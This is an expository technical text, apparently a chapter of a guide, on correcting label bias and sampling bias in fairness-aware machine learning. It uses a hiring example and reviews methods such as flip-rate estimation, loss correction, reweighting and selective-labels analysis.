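Removing the group field may not remove information about group membership. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth, then added points to men's scores and subtracted the same number on average from women's. Their first model used text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a document. They left out the gender field, but the embeddings still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.996. When the shift was 2.5 points in each direction, almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants.

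Isley and colleagues have a language model score each application on hundreds of expert-written criteria, such as past coursework and work experience, and train only on those scores. They report that this narrowed the gap between men and women and selected better applicants, as judged by the original scores. The company needs to know which criteria matter for the job, but it doesn't need to know the flip rate. The criteria can still carry bias into the model to the extent that they reveal gender.

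A more drastic option is to leave the group's records out of the training data. Ceccon and colleagues found that even at a flip rate of 0.2, the disadvantaged group could be better off this way. Collecting more of B's records with the same faulty labels can therefore make things worse for B. Like dropping group membership, leaving B out works only if the rule learned from A suits B.

### Relabelling a sample

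Parikh and colleagues note that label bias mostly affects tasks for which true labels are expensive or impossible to get. But even when checking thousands of labels is too expensive, checking a few hundred may be affordable and can be enough to estimate the flip rate.

Group B's mislabelled data contain 420 positives and 980 negatives. If flips go only from positive to negative, the company needs to check only negatives. Suppose blind reviewers who know how people actually performed assess 200 of them, chosen at random, and overturn 57. That suggests about 280 hidden positives among the 980, which gives

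v = 280 / (280 + 420) = 0.4

With a sample of this size, the estimate will usually be within about five points of the true value. It would rise to 0.43 if reviewers wrongly overturned 5% of the correct negative labels. Including negatives from A and positives from B, as in the blind relabelling described earlier, would make it possible to measure that error and detect any flips in the other direction.

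With the flip rates, the company can invert the label-bias formula:

true probability = (recorded probability − w) / (1 − v − w)

Here w, the rate at which true negatives become recorded positives, is zero. The strong applicants' probability is therefore 0.48/0.6 = 0.8 and the weak applicants' is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, the same as in group A. The company can apply the formula to the scores of a model it has already trained if those scores match the recorded frequencies in group B.

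An error in v affects everyone in B by the same proportion:

| Estimate of v | Strong applicants in B | Weak applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 17% |
| 0.4 (correct) | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 24% |

With a cut-off of 50%, any estimate between 0.04 and 0.76 leads to the right decisions. An estimate above 0.52 must be too high, because it would put the strong applicants' probability above 100%.

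The estimate has to be much more precise if the company is filling a fixed number of posts. In the earlier example with 2,000 posts, an estimate of 0.39 would score B's strong applicants just below A's, and none of them would get a post. An estimate of 0.41 would score them just above A's, and all 700 would get one. Given the uncertainty in v, the company would do better to treat scores this close as ties.

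The correction also becomes more sensitive to errors in the estimated flip rate as the bias grows. If the true flip rate were 0.8, only 16% of B's strong applicants would have positive labels. An estimate of 0.75 would put their true probability at 64%, and an estimate of 0.85 would put it at an impossible 107%.

### Correcting the loss

Instead of adjusting the scores after training, the company can adjust the loss, the penalty for each wrong prediction that training tries to minimise. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, adapt an earlier method to flip rates that differ between groups. If L1 is the loss a prediction would incur if the label were positive and L0 the loss if it were negative, the corrected losses are

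recorded positive: ((1 − w)L1 − vL0) / (1 − v − w)

recorded negative: ((1 − v)L0 − wL1) / (1 − v − w)

Averaged over the possible flips, these equal the loss on the true label. The formulas require v + w to be below 1.

In the running example, where the loss is one per error, the corrected loss is 1.67 for rejecting a recorded positive in B and −0.67 for selecting one. Selecting a recorded negative still has a loss of 1. B's strong applicants include 364 recorded negatives and 336 recorded positives, so selecting them all gives a total loss of 364 − 224 = 140, and rejecting them all gives 336 × 1.67 = 560. These totals equal the numbers of errors on the true labels. Training selects these applicants because that gives the lower loss.

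With the logarithmic loss that many classifiers minimise, the negative penalty has no lower bound, so a flexible model can overfit by becoming ever more certain about individual recorded positives, which keeps lowering its training loss. The company should track the corrected loss on records kept out of training. It does not need unbiased labels for those records, because the same correction applies to them.

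Errors in the estimated flip rates affect this method too. Wang and colleagues prove that using estimates adds at most 4τ times the largest possible loss to the training loss, where τ is the largest error in the flip rates or in the formulas' ratios, which have 1 − v − w in the denominator. Overestimating v by five percentage points gives a τ of 0.15 if v is 0.4, but 1.67 if v is 0.8.

They also correct the fairness constraint, because a constraint that works when flips go one way can do harm when they go both ways. But their formula for the true positive rate is wrong in general. For the best rule in group B, it turns the recorded true positive rate of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.37 into a true positive rate of 0.63, when the real one is 0.80. The proof assumes that among people with the same recorded label, the classifier selects true positives and true negatives equally often. In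 fact, the best rule selects 80% of B's mislabelled people and 20% of its true negatives. The label-bias formula leads to a version that does hold, with every probability taken within the group:

true positive rate = (P(selected and recorded positive) − w × P(selected)) / (P(recorded positive) − w)

Wang and colleagues flipped labels in both directions, at different rates for each group, then tested on unaltered labels. They measured the gap between groups as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. On the Adult income data, training on the corrupted labels gave an accuracy of 76% and a gap of 8.4 points. The corrected loss and constraint, given the true flip rates, raised accuracy to 81% and narrowed the gap to 1.5 points. With estimated flip rates, the gap was just as small, but accuracy was again 76%. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, the correction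 widened the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points.

### Estimating flip rates without trusted labels

Wang and colleagues used confident learning to estimate the flip rates from the corrupted data alone. This requires no reviewers, but it can count irreducible error as wrong labels.

In the running example, it would again treat every label that contradicts an applicant's type as wrong. For group B it would estimate v at 0.52 and w at 0.12, when the correct values are 0.4 and zero. For group A it would estimate both at 0.20, although every label there is correct. With these rates, the inversion formula would give strong applicants a 100% chance of success and weak ones no chance, in both groups. These probabilities would be badly wrong, although the decisions would be right.

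Wang and colleagues also applied the corrected loss to the original Adult data, without adding any flips. Accuracy fell from 84% to 77%, and the gap between groups grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Adult's own labels may be biased, in which case these figures would be misleading. But one would expect this result from correcting labels that were already right, so a company should have evidence of label bias before using the method.

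### Changing borderline labels

In 2009, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a method that doesn't need flip rates. It changes training labels until both groups have the same recorded base rate. A model first ranks everyone by their chance of a positive label. The method then relabels the highest-ranked negatives in B as positive and the same number of the lowest-ranked positives in A as negative. These are the borderline cases, whose labels are most open to doubt.

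In the running example, the company would change 210 labels in each group, bringing both base rates to 45%. All 210 new positives in B would be strong applicants, so 78% of B's strong applicants would have a positive label. Ordinary training would then find the best classifier.

The labels would be less accurate than before, because the method would correct about 129 and spoil about 291. Of the 210 people in B whose labels became positive, about 129 really did well and 81 did not. All 210 changes in A would replace a correct label with a wrong one. The company could avoid the damage in A by changing labels only in B, if it knew that A's were accurate. Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, also object that changing labels may have legal implications because it amounts to training on falsified data.

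### Reweighting without changing labels

Jiang and Nachum change how much each record counts and leave the labels as they are. They imagine a labeller who tries to be accurate but is biased against a group. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, such as equal base rates, and that the recorded labels violate it by some amount. They also assume that, of all the ways to label people with that amount of bias, the labeller's is the closest to the truth, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

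This assumption determines how the recorded and true probabilities are related. For everyone in group B,

true odds = e^λ × recorded odds

where λ is a single unknown number. (For demographic parity, the exact solution also changes A's odds, but the algorithm ignores this, which suits the running example because A's records are accurate.) To undo the bias, the company gives each recorded positive in B the weight e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and each recorded negative the weight 1 / (1 + e^λ). Records from A all have the weight 1/2.

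The algorithm finds λ by trial and error:

1. Set λ to zero, give every record the same weight and train a classifier.
2. Subtract the overall selection rate from B's selection rate.
3. Multiply the result by a step size and subtract it from λ, so that λ rises if the classifier selects too few members of B.
4. Recalculate the weights and train again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

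In the running example, the first classifier rejects everyone in B, so B's selection rate is 0. The overall rate is 37.5%, so with a step size of 1, λ rises to 0.375. Each recorded positive in B now counts 1.45 times as much as a recorded negative, which is enough for the next classifier to select B's strong applicants. The selection rates are then equal, so λ stops changing.

The decisions are right but the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the company instead counted each positive 7/3 times as much as a negative, which brings B's base rate to 50%. The strong applicants would have 784 weighted positives and 364 negatives, a positive rate of 68%. The weak applicants would have 196 and 616, a rate of 24%. The true rates are 80% and 20%. No single weight can produce both, because the strong applicants' positives would need to count 4.33 times and the weak applicants' 1.83 times.

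This is because Jiang and Nachum assume that bias multiplies the odds by a constant, as sampling bias does in this example. Random label flips multiply the probabilities instead. Their method, presented as a correction for label bias, would therefore restore the true probabilities exactly in the sampled data, where every label is correct, but not in the mislabelled data.

Their guarantee depends on this assumption. They prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels with a different mix of features. They also show that, if the true and recorded probabilities change smoothly with the features and the company has the right λ, the learned probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. The guaranteed error shrinks slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)), where n is the number of records and D the number of features. With ten features, halving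 it would take almost 17 million times as much data. The paper also gives a version for data that vary in fewer dimensions, but neither result shows that the algorithm finds the right λ.

Still, the method can work well when only the decisions matter. Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of 20% of the training images in the MNIST set of handwritten digits to "2", then trained a classifier with the constraint that 2s should make up 10% of its predictions. Its accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training on the changed labels and 97.9% for training on the true labels. Few digits are ambiguous, so a classifier can recognise them correctly even if its probabilities are inaccurate.

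The company also has to choose the right fairness criterion, because removing a real difference between groups can do harm. Ionescu and colleagues simulated accurately labelled medical data and applied Kamiran and Calders's weights, which follow a different formula but also remove the gap in base rates. When a minority group truly had a higher rate of a disease, reweighting raised the share of its cases that the model missed by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed the harm.

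### Learning weights from a small trusted set

*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents Fair-BADS, a method that gives each training record its own weight. It finds the weights using a small trusted dataset in which labels depend on people's features but not on their group. The features must also be independent of the group, which is hard to achieve in a real sample.

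For each group, the method keeps 20 candidate solutions, each consisting of a model and a set of weights. It repeatedly adjusts them to fit both the weighted training records and the trusted data, while keeping the average weight near a chosen level. It also pulls the groups' solutions towards a shared centre, which keeps the two groups' models similar.

Zhang and colleagues tested three versions on predicting gender from photographs of faces, after corrupting some of the labels. The table compares ordinary training with the version that uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one set of solutions must be moved to match another. The bias level was 0.4, and the gap is the paper's equal-opportunity measure.

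| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Fair-BADS | Gap, ordinary | Gap, Fair-BADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW-A | 82.1% | 85.9% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| FairFace | 65.6% | 66.2% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| UTKFace | 77.0% | 78.7% | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The improvement on LFW-A is large, but the gap on UTKFace didn't narrow. At the lower bias level of 0.2, all three versions had a wider gap on UTKFace than ordinary training did. Each result averages only three runs, so small differences mean little.

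Without a trusted set, Zhang and colleagues used the predictions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from elsewhere. On LFW-A, accuracy at the higher bias level was 84.7% and the gap was 0.10, still better than ordinary training. But any bias in CLIP's predictions would become part of the standard for choosing the weights.

### When flips depend on features

Most of these corrections assume that the manager was equally likely to mislabel any successful member of B. Suppose instead that half of B's strong applicants have foreign degrees, and that the manager gave negative labels to all 280 strong applicants with foreign degrees who did well, but to no other successful applicants. The overall flip rate is still 0.4 and B's recorded base rate is still 30%. The table shows the share of positive labels, or the estimated probability, that each remedy would give.

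| Group B | Strong, foreign degree | Strong, other degree | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Recorded labels | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Sales target as the label | 78% | 78% | 42% |
| Leaving out group and country of degree | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Dividing by 0.6 | 0% | 133% | 33% |
| Changing 210 borderline labels in each group | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Counting positives 7/3 times | 0% | 90% | 37% |

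The last three remedies reject everyone with a foreign degree. Loss correction uses the same flip rate as dividing by 0.6, so it fails for the same reason. Changing borderline labels is especially harmful here because the people whom the manager mislabelled now rank last, so all 210 new positive labels in B go to people who did not do well. Jiang and Nachum's algorithm would never converge, because it would keep raising λ until the classifier accepted all of B's weak applicants, then lowering it until the classifier rejected them.

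A better label works because it doesn't depend on what the manager did. Leaving out the country of the degree also works, but the company would first have to suspect that feature. The impossible 133% is a clue that the flip rate isn't the same for everyone.

Some newer methods, such as *GFLC* (2025), try to correct labels when the errors depend on people's features. GFLC also aims for a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. But demographic parity can't be used to identify the applicants the manager overlooked, because accepting 350 of B's weak applicants would equalise the selection rates just as well as accepting the 350 with foreign degrees.

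Checking a sample of labels can show who was overlooked if the sample includes enough of those people. The strong applicants from B with foreign degrees make up about 6% of all applicants, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about six of them. Fair-BADS has the same problem, because it could learn to ignore the manager's negative labels only if the trusted set had enough of these applicants. The company should therefore draw a separate sample from each type of applicant whose labels it has reason to doubt. Normally it would then estimate a separate flip rate for each type, but here the rate for foreign degrees is 100%, so the formula would divide zero by zero. The manager's labels for these applicants contain no information, and the company would have to train on the reviewers' labels instead.

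## Correcting a biased sample

When the labels are right but people are missing from the sample, a company can collect data on more people or give more weight to the records it has. The choice depends on who is missing. If the filter in the running example stayed in place, the company could collect ten times as many records and still find a base rate of 30% in group B, because the filter would remove the same share of B's successes. More records from the same source help only if the group's sample is too small but otherwise representative.

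### When more records help

Chen and colleagues split a group's error into variance, noise and statistical bias. Uniform under-sampling raises the variance, and collecting more records reduces it. More records don't reduce the other two: reducing the noise requires better features, and reducing the statistical bias requires a more flexible model.

To see whether more records would help, the company can train the same model on a quarter, a half and all of its data and plot B's error against the amount of data. If the error is still falling when all the data is used, collecting more is worthwhile. On the Adult income data, Chen and colleagues found that the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. By extending the curves, they estimated that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave gaps of about 0.04 in false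 negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates.

Chen and colleagues then looked for types of people with unusually large gaps. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the high-earning men. They suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, since the existing features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women.

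A flat curve doesn't show whether the remaining error is noise or statistical bias. Both depend on a comparison with the best classifier, which *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes researchers usually don't have. Trying a more flexible model on the same records gives a partial answer. The noise is the same for both models, so any lasting improvement must come from reducing another part of the error.

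### Group weights and separate models

If the company can't collect more records, it can weight the existing records by group. The usual weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the data. After the company loses a random half of B's records, B makes up a seventh of the remaining 4,900 records instead of a quarter. The weights are then 1.75 for B and 0.875 for A, so each record from B counts twice as much as one from A.

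Reweighting matters only when the groups share a rule. In the earlier small-firms case, 600 of A's weak applicants had the same features as B's strong ones, and losing half of B lowered the share of positives among all applicants with those features from 52% to 42%. Doubling the weight of B's records restores it to 52%. If each group has its own rule, doubling the weights turns the 280 positives and 70 negatives among B's strong applicants into 560 and 140, so the share of positives stays at 80%.

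Separate rules work better in that case. On the full population, the shared rule selects all 1,300 people with those features and makes 620 errors, whereas separate rules make 260. But each separate rule has fewer training records. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that separate models raised the error rates for both groups. The company should compare both designs on records it has kept out of training.

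Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) tested group weights on five datasets in *Representation Matters*, varying each group's share of a fixed number of records. The weights helped most when one group was very scarce. They made little difference on Adult and on data about online courses, and slightly worsened predictions of book ratings. Even where they helped, a better mix of records helped more. A heavily weighted group still contains only a few people, and the weights increase the effect of chance differences among them.

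### Deciding which records to collect

Rolf and colleagues also ask what mix of records would minimise the error rate for the whole population. They extend Chen and colleagues' curve with a term for the total number of records, because each group can also learn from the other:

group's error = k × (group's records)^(−t) + m × (all records)^(−u) + d

If t is the same for both groups, the best share of records for each group is proportional to

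(population share × k)^(1/(1 + t))

In the running example, B makes up 25% of the population. If k is the same for each group and t is 1/2, B should make up 32% of the records. The first few hundred records from a group improve predictions for that group more than later records do, so over-representing the smaller group reduces errors both in that group and overall.

The size of this effect depends on t. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves for ten groups, and in eight of them t was about 0.2 or less. A t of 0.2 would put B's best share at only 29%. The formula assumes that t is the same across groups, but the fitted values varied, and Rolf and colleagues warn against taking them literally.

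They had some success with a less rigid approach. They fitted curves to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, then chose the mix that would minimise the larger of the two genres' predicted errors. On average, this gave the genre with the higher error a lower error than either equal numbers or population shares did, without raising the overall error. The results varied considerably across the ten trials.

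A group's share of the training data sometimes hardly affects a model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied that share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its final training included only them or none of them. But a skin-lesion model was almost ten points less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on images from that source.

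Their explanation is that if a model's internal representations of people with the same label are similar across groups, records from one group can replace records from the other. They prove a version of this using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between the groups' representations is at most ε within each label, changing the mix of groups can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

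A company can therefore measure the distance before paying for more records. Alloula and colleagues found that two large radiology models separated images more by type than by gender or ethnicity. As they predicted, balancing the data by type of image raised accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. This may also explain why Ceccon and colleagues found that deleting most of a group often did little harm. But the experiments swapped records between groups instead of adding any, so a short distance shows only that the mix is unimportant, and the dataset may still be too small.

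### Records from another source

Often the only extra records available come from another source. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one US hospital, then added 1,000 from another. On average across hospitals, the best choice of second hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

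Adding another hospital's data tended to improve the model's accuracy for a group when it brought the share of positives that the model predicted for that group closer to the true share. The more obvious criteria for choosing a source did not predict the improvement. These were the change in the group's share of the data, the number of its records and the similarity between the two hospitals' patients. The link between the predicted share and accuracy is partly arithmetic, because the difference between the predicted and true shares can never exceed the model's error rate. Checking that difference also requires trustworthy labels for the group, and a company that has them might as well measure accuracy directly.

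Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models' scores after training and report that this improved the worst outcomes. Their averages support this only for white patients. With the worst choice of hospital, recalibration increased the loss for Black patients from 4.1 to 5.9 points, and for patients in the "other" category from 3.4 to 13.0.

### Weighting the missing positives back in

For label-dependent under-sampling, each record's weight should be 1 divided by its probability of staying in the data. A record kept with probability b counts 1/b times when it appears, so on average it contributes b × 1/b = 1, as in a complete dataset. The weighted training loss therefore matches, on average, the loss on the complete dataset. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this idea for surveys in 1952.

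In the running example, b+ is 3/7 and b- is 1, so B's positives get a weight of 7/3 and its negatives keep a weight of 1. The 240 strong positives count as 560 and the 60 weak ones as 140. The negatives stay at 140 strong and 560 weak, so the weighted records match the accurate ones exactly. Ordinary training already made the right decisions here, but weighting also corrects the probabilities, to 80% for strong applicants and 20% for weak ones. If the company had 2,000 posts to fill, B's strong applicants would now tie with A's instead of losing every post to them.

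The price is less precision. A common measure is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

B's effective sample size is 1,400² / 2,333, or 840, although B has 1,000 records. B's estimated base rate therefore has a standard error of 1.7 points, the same as in a simple random sample of 840 people. The loss grows as the sample includes fewer of B's positives. If b+ were 0.1, B would have 770 records but an effective sample size of only 255, because 70 positives would stand in for 700.

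### Where the retention rates come from

A headcount is the easiest source. If the application log lists 1,400 people from B, then

300/b+ + 700/b- = 1,400

This is one equation with two unknowns. If the company knows that no negatives are missing, then b+ = 3/7. But b+ = b- = 5/7 also satisfies the equation, and would mean that the omissions were random and the true base rate was 30%.

A reference sample with trusted labels gives a direct estimate of the true base rate. The weight for positives relative to negatives is the odds of a positive label in that sample divided by the odds in the company's records. With a reference sample of 200 people from B, the estimated weight would usually fall between 1.8 and 3.1, and chance variation in the company's own records would widen that range.

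The reference sample doesn't need labels if the omissions depend only on them. Suppose it shows that half of B's applicants are strong. If w is the relative weight for positives, the weighted records must show the same share:

(240w + 140) / (300w + 700) = 1/2

Solving this gives w = 7/3. An unlabelled sample needs about 500 people to match the precision of 200 labelled people, but collecting features is usually much cheaper than waiting to see how people perform.

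If the company has no outside data, it can assume equal base rates, as Blum and Stangl do, which again gives 7/3. This assumption is the weakest of the three sources because it removes any real difference between the groups along with the bias.

If the company estimates the weight on positives from several sources, disagreement between the estimates can show that it has misunderstood the bias. In the running example, the headcount (with no negatives missing), the feature mix and the equal base rates all give a weight of 7/3. In the earlier case where half of B's strong candidates never applied, the same sources would give 1.8, 3.5 and 1.5. No single weight can fit all three because which candidates were missing depended on features, not labels.

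As with flip rates, a rough estimate of the weight is enough for yes-or-no decisions but not for filling a fixed number of posts. In the running example, any weight between 0.6 and 9.3 gives the right rule when the cut-off is 50%.

### Kamiran and Calders's reweighing

The weights that Kamiran and Calders proposed need no retention rates. Every combination of group and label gets the weight

(group's share of the data × label's share of the data) / (combination's share of the data)

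The numerator is the share the combination would have if group and label were unrelated, so the weighted groups have equal base rates. Favier and colleagues show what this does to the odds for people with the same features:

new odds = P(group | negative) / P(group | positive) × recorded odds

with both probabilities taken from the biased data. Reweighing therefore multiplies each group's odds by a constant, as label-dependent sampling does. Favier and colleagues prove that it exactly cancels the sampling bias if the groups truly have equal base rates and the data still contain the right overall share of positives.

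The running example meets only one of these conditions. The groups have equal base rates, but losing 400 of B's positives lowers the overall share of positives from 50% to 46%. B makes up 25% of the recorded negatives and 12.5% of the recorded positives, so reweighing doubles B's odds when it should multiply them by 7/3. It also lowers A's odds slightly, although A's records were accurate. Strong applicants end up with a probability of 77% in both groups, and weak ones with 18%. These probabilities are a little low, but they are the same for both groups, which is enough to rank applicants fairly. Reweighing also leaves B's total weight at 1,000, so B would still have too little influence on a shared model.

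*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) proves that reweighing keeps the error on the true population within a fixed multiple of the best classifier's error, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The guarantee covers any b+ above zero, but it is far too loose to use. For the running example the multiple is 432, so the bound allows an error rate of 8,640%. Getting the extra term below five percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 750 million records. Under the bound, the required number of records also grows with 1/b+², whereas the effective sample size in this example suggests growth closer to 1/b+.

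### When omissions depend on features

Under covariate shift, the data has the wrong mix of features, but people with any given features still have the right success rate. The correction again weights each person by 1 divided by their probability of staying in the data, but that probability now depends on the features instead of the label. If half of B's strong candidates never apply, each strong applicant should count twice.

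When there are many features, the company can train a second model to distinguish its own records from a reference sample, which doesn't need labels. It then weights each of its records by the model's estimated odds that the record came from the reference sample, adjusted for the sizes of the two samples. This gives more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in the company's data.

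The table compares both remedies on both kinds of sample. The label weights equalise the base rates, and the feature weights make half of B strong.

| Omissions in B | Weights | Strong applicants' share of B | Strong: positive | Weak: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on the label | None | 38% | 63% | 10% |
| Depend on the label | Label | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Depend on the label | Feature | 50% | 63% | 10% |
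| Depend on features | None | 33% | 80% | 20% |
| Depend on features | Label | 39% | 86% | 27% |
| Depend on features | Feature | 50% | 80% | 20% |

When the omissions depend on features, the probabilities are right without weights, so a model flexible enough to learn them doesn't need a correction. But the weights do correct the recorded true positive rate, raising it from 0.67 to 0.80, so a company that wants to impose equal opportunity should apply the weights first.

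These weights fail if some people could never enter the data, and they give imprecise estimates if some people rarely do. Suppose an automatic filter discards almost every CV with a foreign degree, and only 7 of the 350 strong applicants from B with foreign degrees get through. Each of the seven would need a weight of 50, which would reduce the effective sample size of B's 1,057 records to 106. Capping the weights at 10 would raise it to 717, but the seven would then represent 70 people instead of 350.

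If nobody with a foreign degree got through, the weight would be 1 divided by zero. The company could double the weight of the other strong applicants, but this would assume that the two kinds of degree predict success equally well, which the company couldn't confirm from its records. It would have to switch off the filter for a while and collect the missing records.

### Unfairness that remains under selective labels

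If the company based its hiring decisions only on recorded features, selective labels are a form of covariate shift, and the rejected applicants can be included in the reference sample.

Without this correction, a fairness constraint can harm the group it is meant to protect. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study classifiers that meet equal opportunity on the people whom a past policy selected but not on everyone the classifiers will be applied to. Suppose the company knows outcomes for everyone in A, but in B it hired all the strong applicants and a random quarter of the weak ones. The records then contain 560 strong positives from B and 35 weak ones. The best rule has a recorded true positive rate of 94% in B and 80% in A, so B seems to have an advantage. The most accurate way to equalize the recorded rates is to reject 15%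 of B's strong applicants. Both recorded rates are then 80%, but B's actual true positive rate is only 68%.

Kallus and Zhou trace this to a "disparate benefit of the doubt". The company took chances on weak applicants from A but on few from B, so the recorded hires from B look better than the group as a whole, and a cut-off based on them is too strict. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, the usual adjustment always set a higher cut-off for the disadvantaged group than complete data would have. Weighting the records to match the full applicant pool corrected this. In the hiring example, counting each weak hire from B four times brings the recorded true positive rate back to 80%, and the best rule meets the constraint again.

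### When the decision-maker knew more than the records show

Weights based on recorded features are not enough if the manager also used unrecorded information, such as impressions from an interview. Suppose 80% of strong applicants in each group would do well, but the manager can partly tell which ones would and demands more from group B.

| Strong applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,100 | 700 |
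| Hired | 1,800 | 400 |
| Hired and did well | 1,530 (85% of hires) | 360 (90% of hires) |
| Rejected but would have done well | 150 of 300 (50%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |

Giving each of B's hires a weight of 1.75 brings the headcount back to 700, but the success rate stays at 90% because weighting treats the rejected applicants as if they were as likely to succeed as the hired ones.

This error favours group B, which the manager discriminated against. Rambachan and Roth argue in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) that prejudice in selection can reverse the bias a model learns. Because the manager set a higher bar for B, the people hired from it are better than their recorded features suggest. A model trained on the performance of those hired therefore scores B's strong applicants at 90% and A's at 85%.

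The argument depends on how the company builds its training data. According to *Bias In, Bias Out?*, the model must learn the outcome of interest from people whose outcome is known. The usual inherited bias returns if the model learns to predict the human decision or if the company records everyone it rejected as a failure. The paper also assumes that the labels are unbiased. The table shows the scores strong applicants would get in each case. The last row assumes that the manager also rates the people hired and gives negative ratings to 40% of the successful hires from B.

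| Training data | Strong, A | Strong, B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of those hired | 85% | 90% |
| The decision to hire | 86% | 57% |
| Performance, with rejected applicants as failures | 73% | 51% |
| The manager's biased ratings of those hired | 85% | 54% |

The kind of prejudice also matters. If the manager ignored interviews with B's applicants and hired 400 of the strong applicants from B at random, 80% of them would do well, against 85% of A's hires. The model would then favour A, even though its training data contained only true outcomes. A company therefore can't count on the model to correct for its managers' prejudice without knowing how they chose.

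A year earlier, Kallus and Zhou described their result as "bias in, bias out", but the two findings are compatible. In both, harsh screening makes the people on record from B look better than B as a whole. With one cut-off for everyone, this can help B. If the company instead sets B's cut-off to equalise recorded true positive rates, B's apparent advantage makes that cut-off stricter.

### Learning about the people who were rejected

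Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers, as in the New York bail study, can also show how well a model would choose. Kallus and Zhou describe how Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used this idea for bail decisions. In hiring, suppose two managers each see 100 similar applicants. The lenient one hires 80. The strict one hires 60, and 15 of them fail. The company can take the lenient manager's 80 hires, remove the 20 whom the model ranks lowest and count the failures among the remaining 60. If 12 of them failed, the model chose better than the strict manager.

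This comparison requires no assumption about what the managers noticed, but it can't be used to assess the 20 people whom even the lenient manager rejected. It also doesn't test for fairness, as Kallus and Zhou point out. A model could pass the test while wrongly removing more people from B than from A.

The most direct remedy is to accept a few rejected applicants at random. If the company hired 30 of B's 300 rejected strong applicants, about 20 would do well. Each of the 30 had a known 10% chance of entering the data, so each gets a weight of 10, and the 20 successes represent 200. Adding the 360 successes among the manager's own hires gives 560 out of 700, or 80%. This works whatever the manager saw in the interviews. With only 30 random hires, the estimate would have a standard error of almost four percentage points, and about ten of the hires would not work out. A bank could limit its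 losses by making its random loans small.

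## Experiments that inject each bias on purpose

Researchers can't tell whether a correction worked on an ordinary biased dataset, because the true labels and the missing people are unknown. They get around this by adding the bias themselves. They treat a dataset as unbiased, set part of it aside for testing, corrupt the rest by a known amount and train models on the corrupted part. They then test the models on the untouched part to measure how much damage the bias did and how much of it a correction repaired.

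These experiments can drop some of the assumptions that the proofs need, such as unlimited data or a separate rule for each group. But the injected bias is usually as simple as the bias in the theory: labels are flipped, or people left out, at random among those with the same group and label. Such an experiment can't show what happens when a manager marks down only applicants with foreign degrees.

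### The first simulations

Wick and colleagues used two sources of data. They generated one dataset from scratch, making the features and true labels independent of group. For the other they took COMPAS and declared its records of reoffending within two years to be the truth. They then dropped some records so that both groups had the same base rate. They compared six models:

- an ordinary classifier trained on the biased labels;
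- the same classifier trained on the true labels, as an ideal;
- random guessing at the rates in the biased labels;
- a classifier with a penalty for unequal selection, computed on the training records;
- a logistic regression with Kamiran and Calders's weights;
- a classifier with the same penalty, computed on unlabelled records that had no sampling bias.

The penalty pushes the model towards demographic parity. Training minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of

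(average predicted probability in A − average predicted probability in B)²

Under label bias, all three fairness methods beat the ordinary classifier on the true labels, and their lead grew with the bias. When Wick and colleagues scored the same models against the biased labels, the fairer ones sometimes looked less accurate. They also tested the methods on COMPAS without equalising the base rates. The fairness methods then lowered accuracy when label bias was small, because they imposed an equality between groups that did not hold, and raised it only once the bias was large enough.

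To inject sampling bias, the researchers made positive training records less likely to belong to the disadvantaged group. The ordinary classifier then selected too few people from that group. The weights and the penalty on the training records both overcorrected, so those models selected too few people from the advantaged group instead. Only the penalty on unlabelled records kept the two groups' selection rates nearly equal at every level of bias.

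The results for the penalty match the theory's predictions, because label-dependent under-sampling changes the mix of features and label bias doesn't. In the running example, the penalty would push B's scores too high if applied to the sampled data. On the full pool of applicants, the gap would be zero and the penalty would not change the correct model. The company could therefore use this method if it had the features of a representative set of applicants, even without their outcomes.

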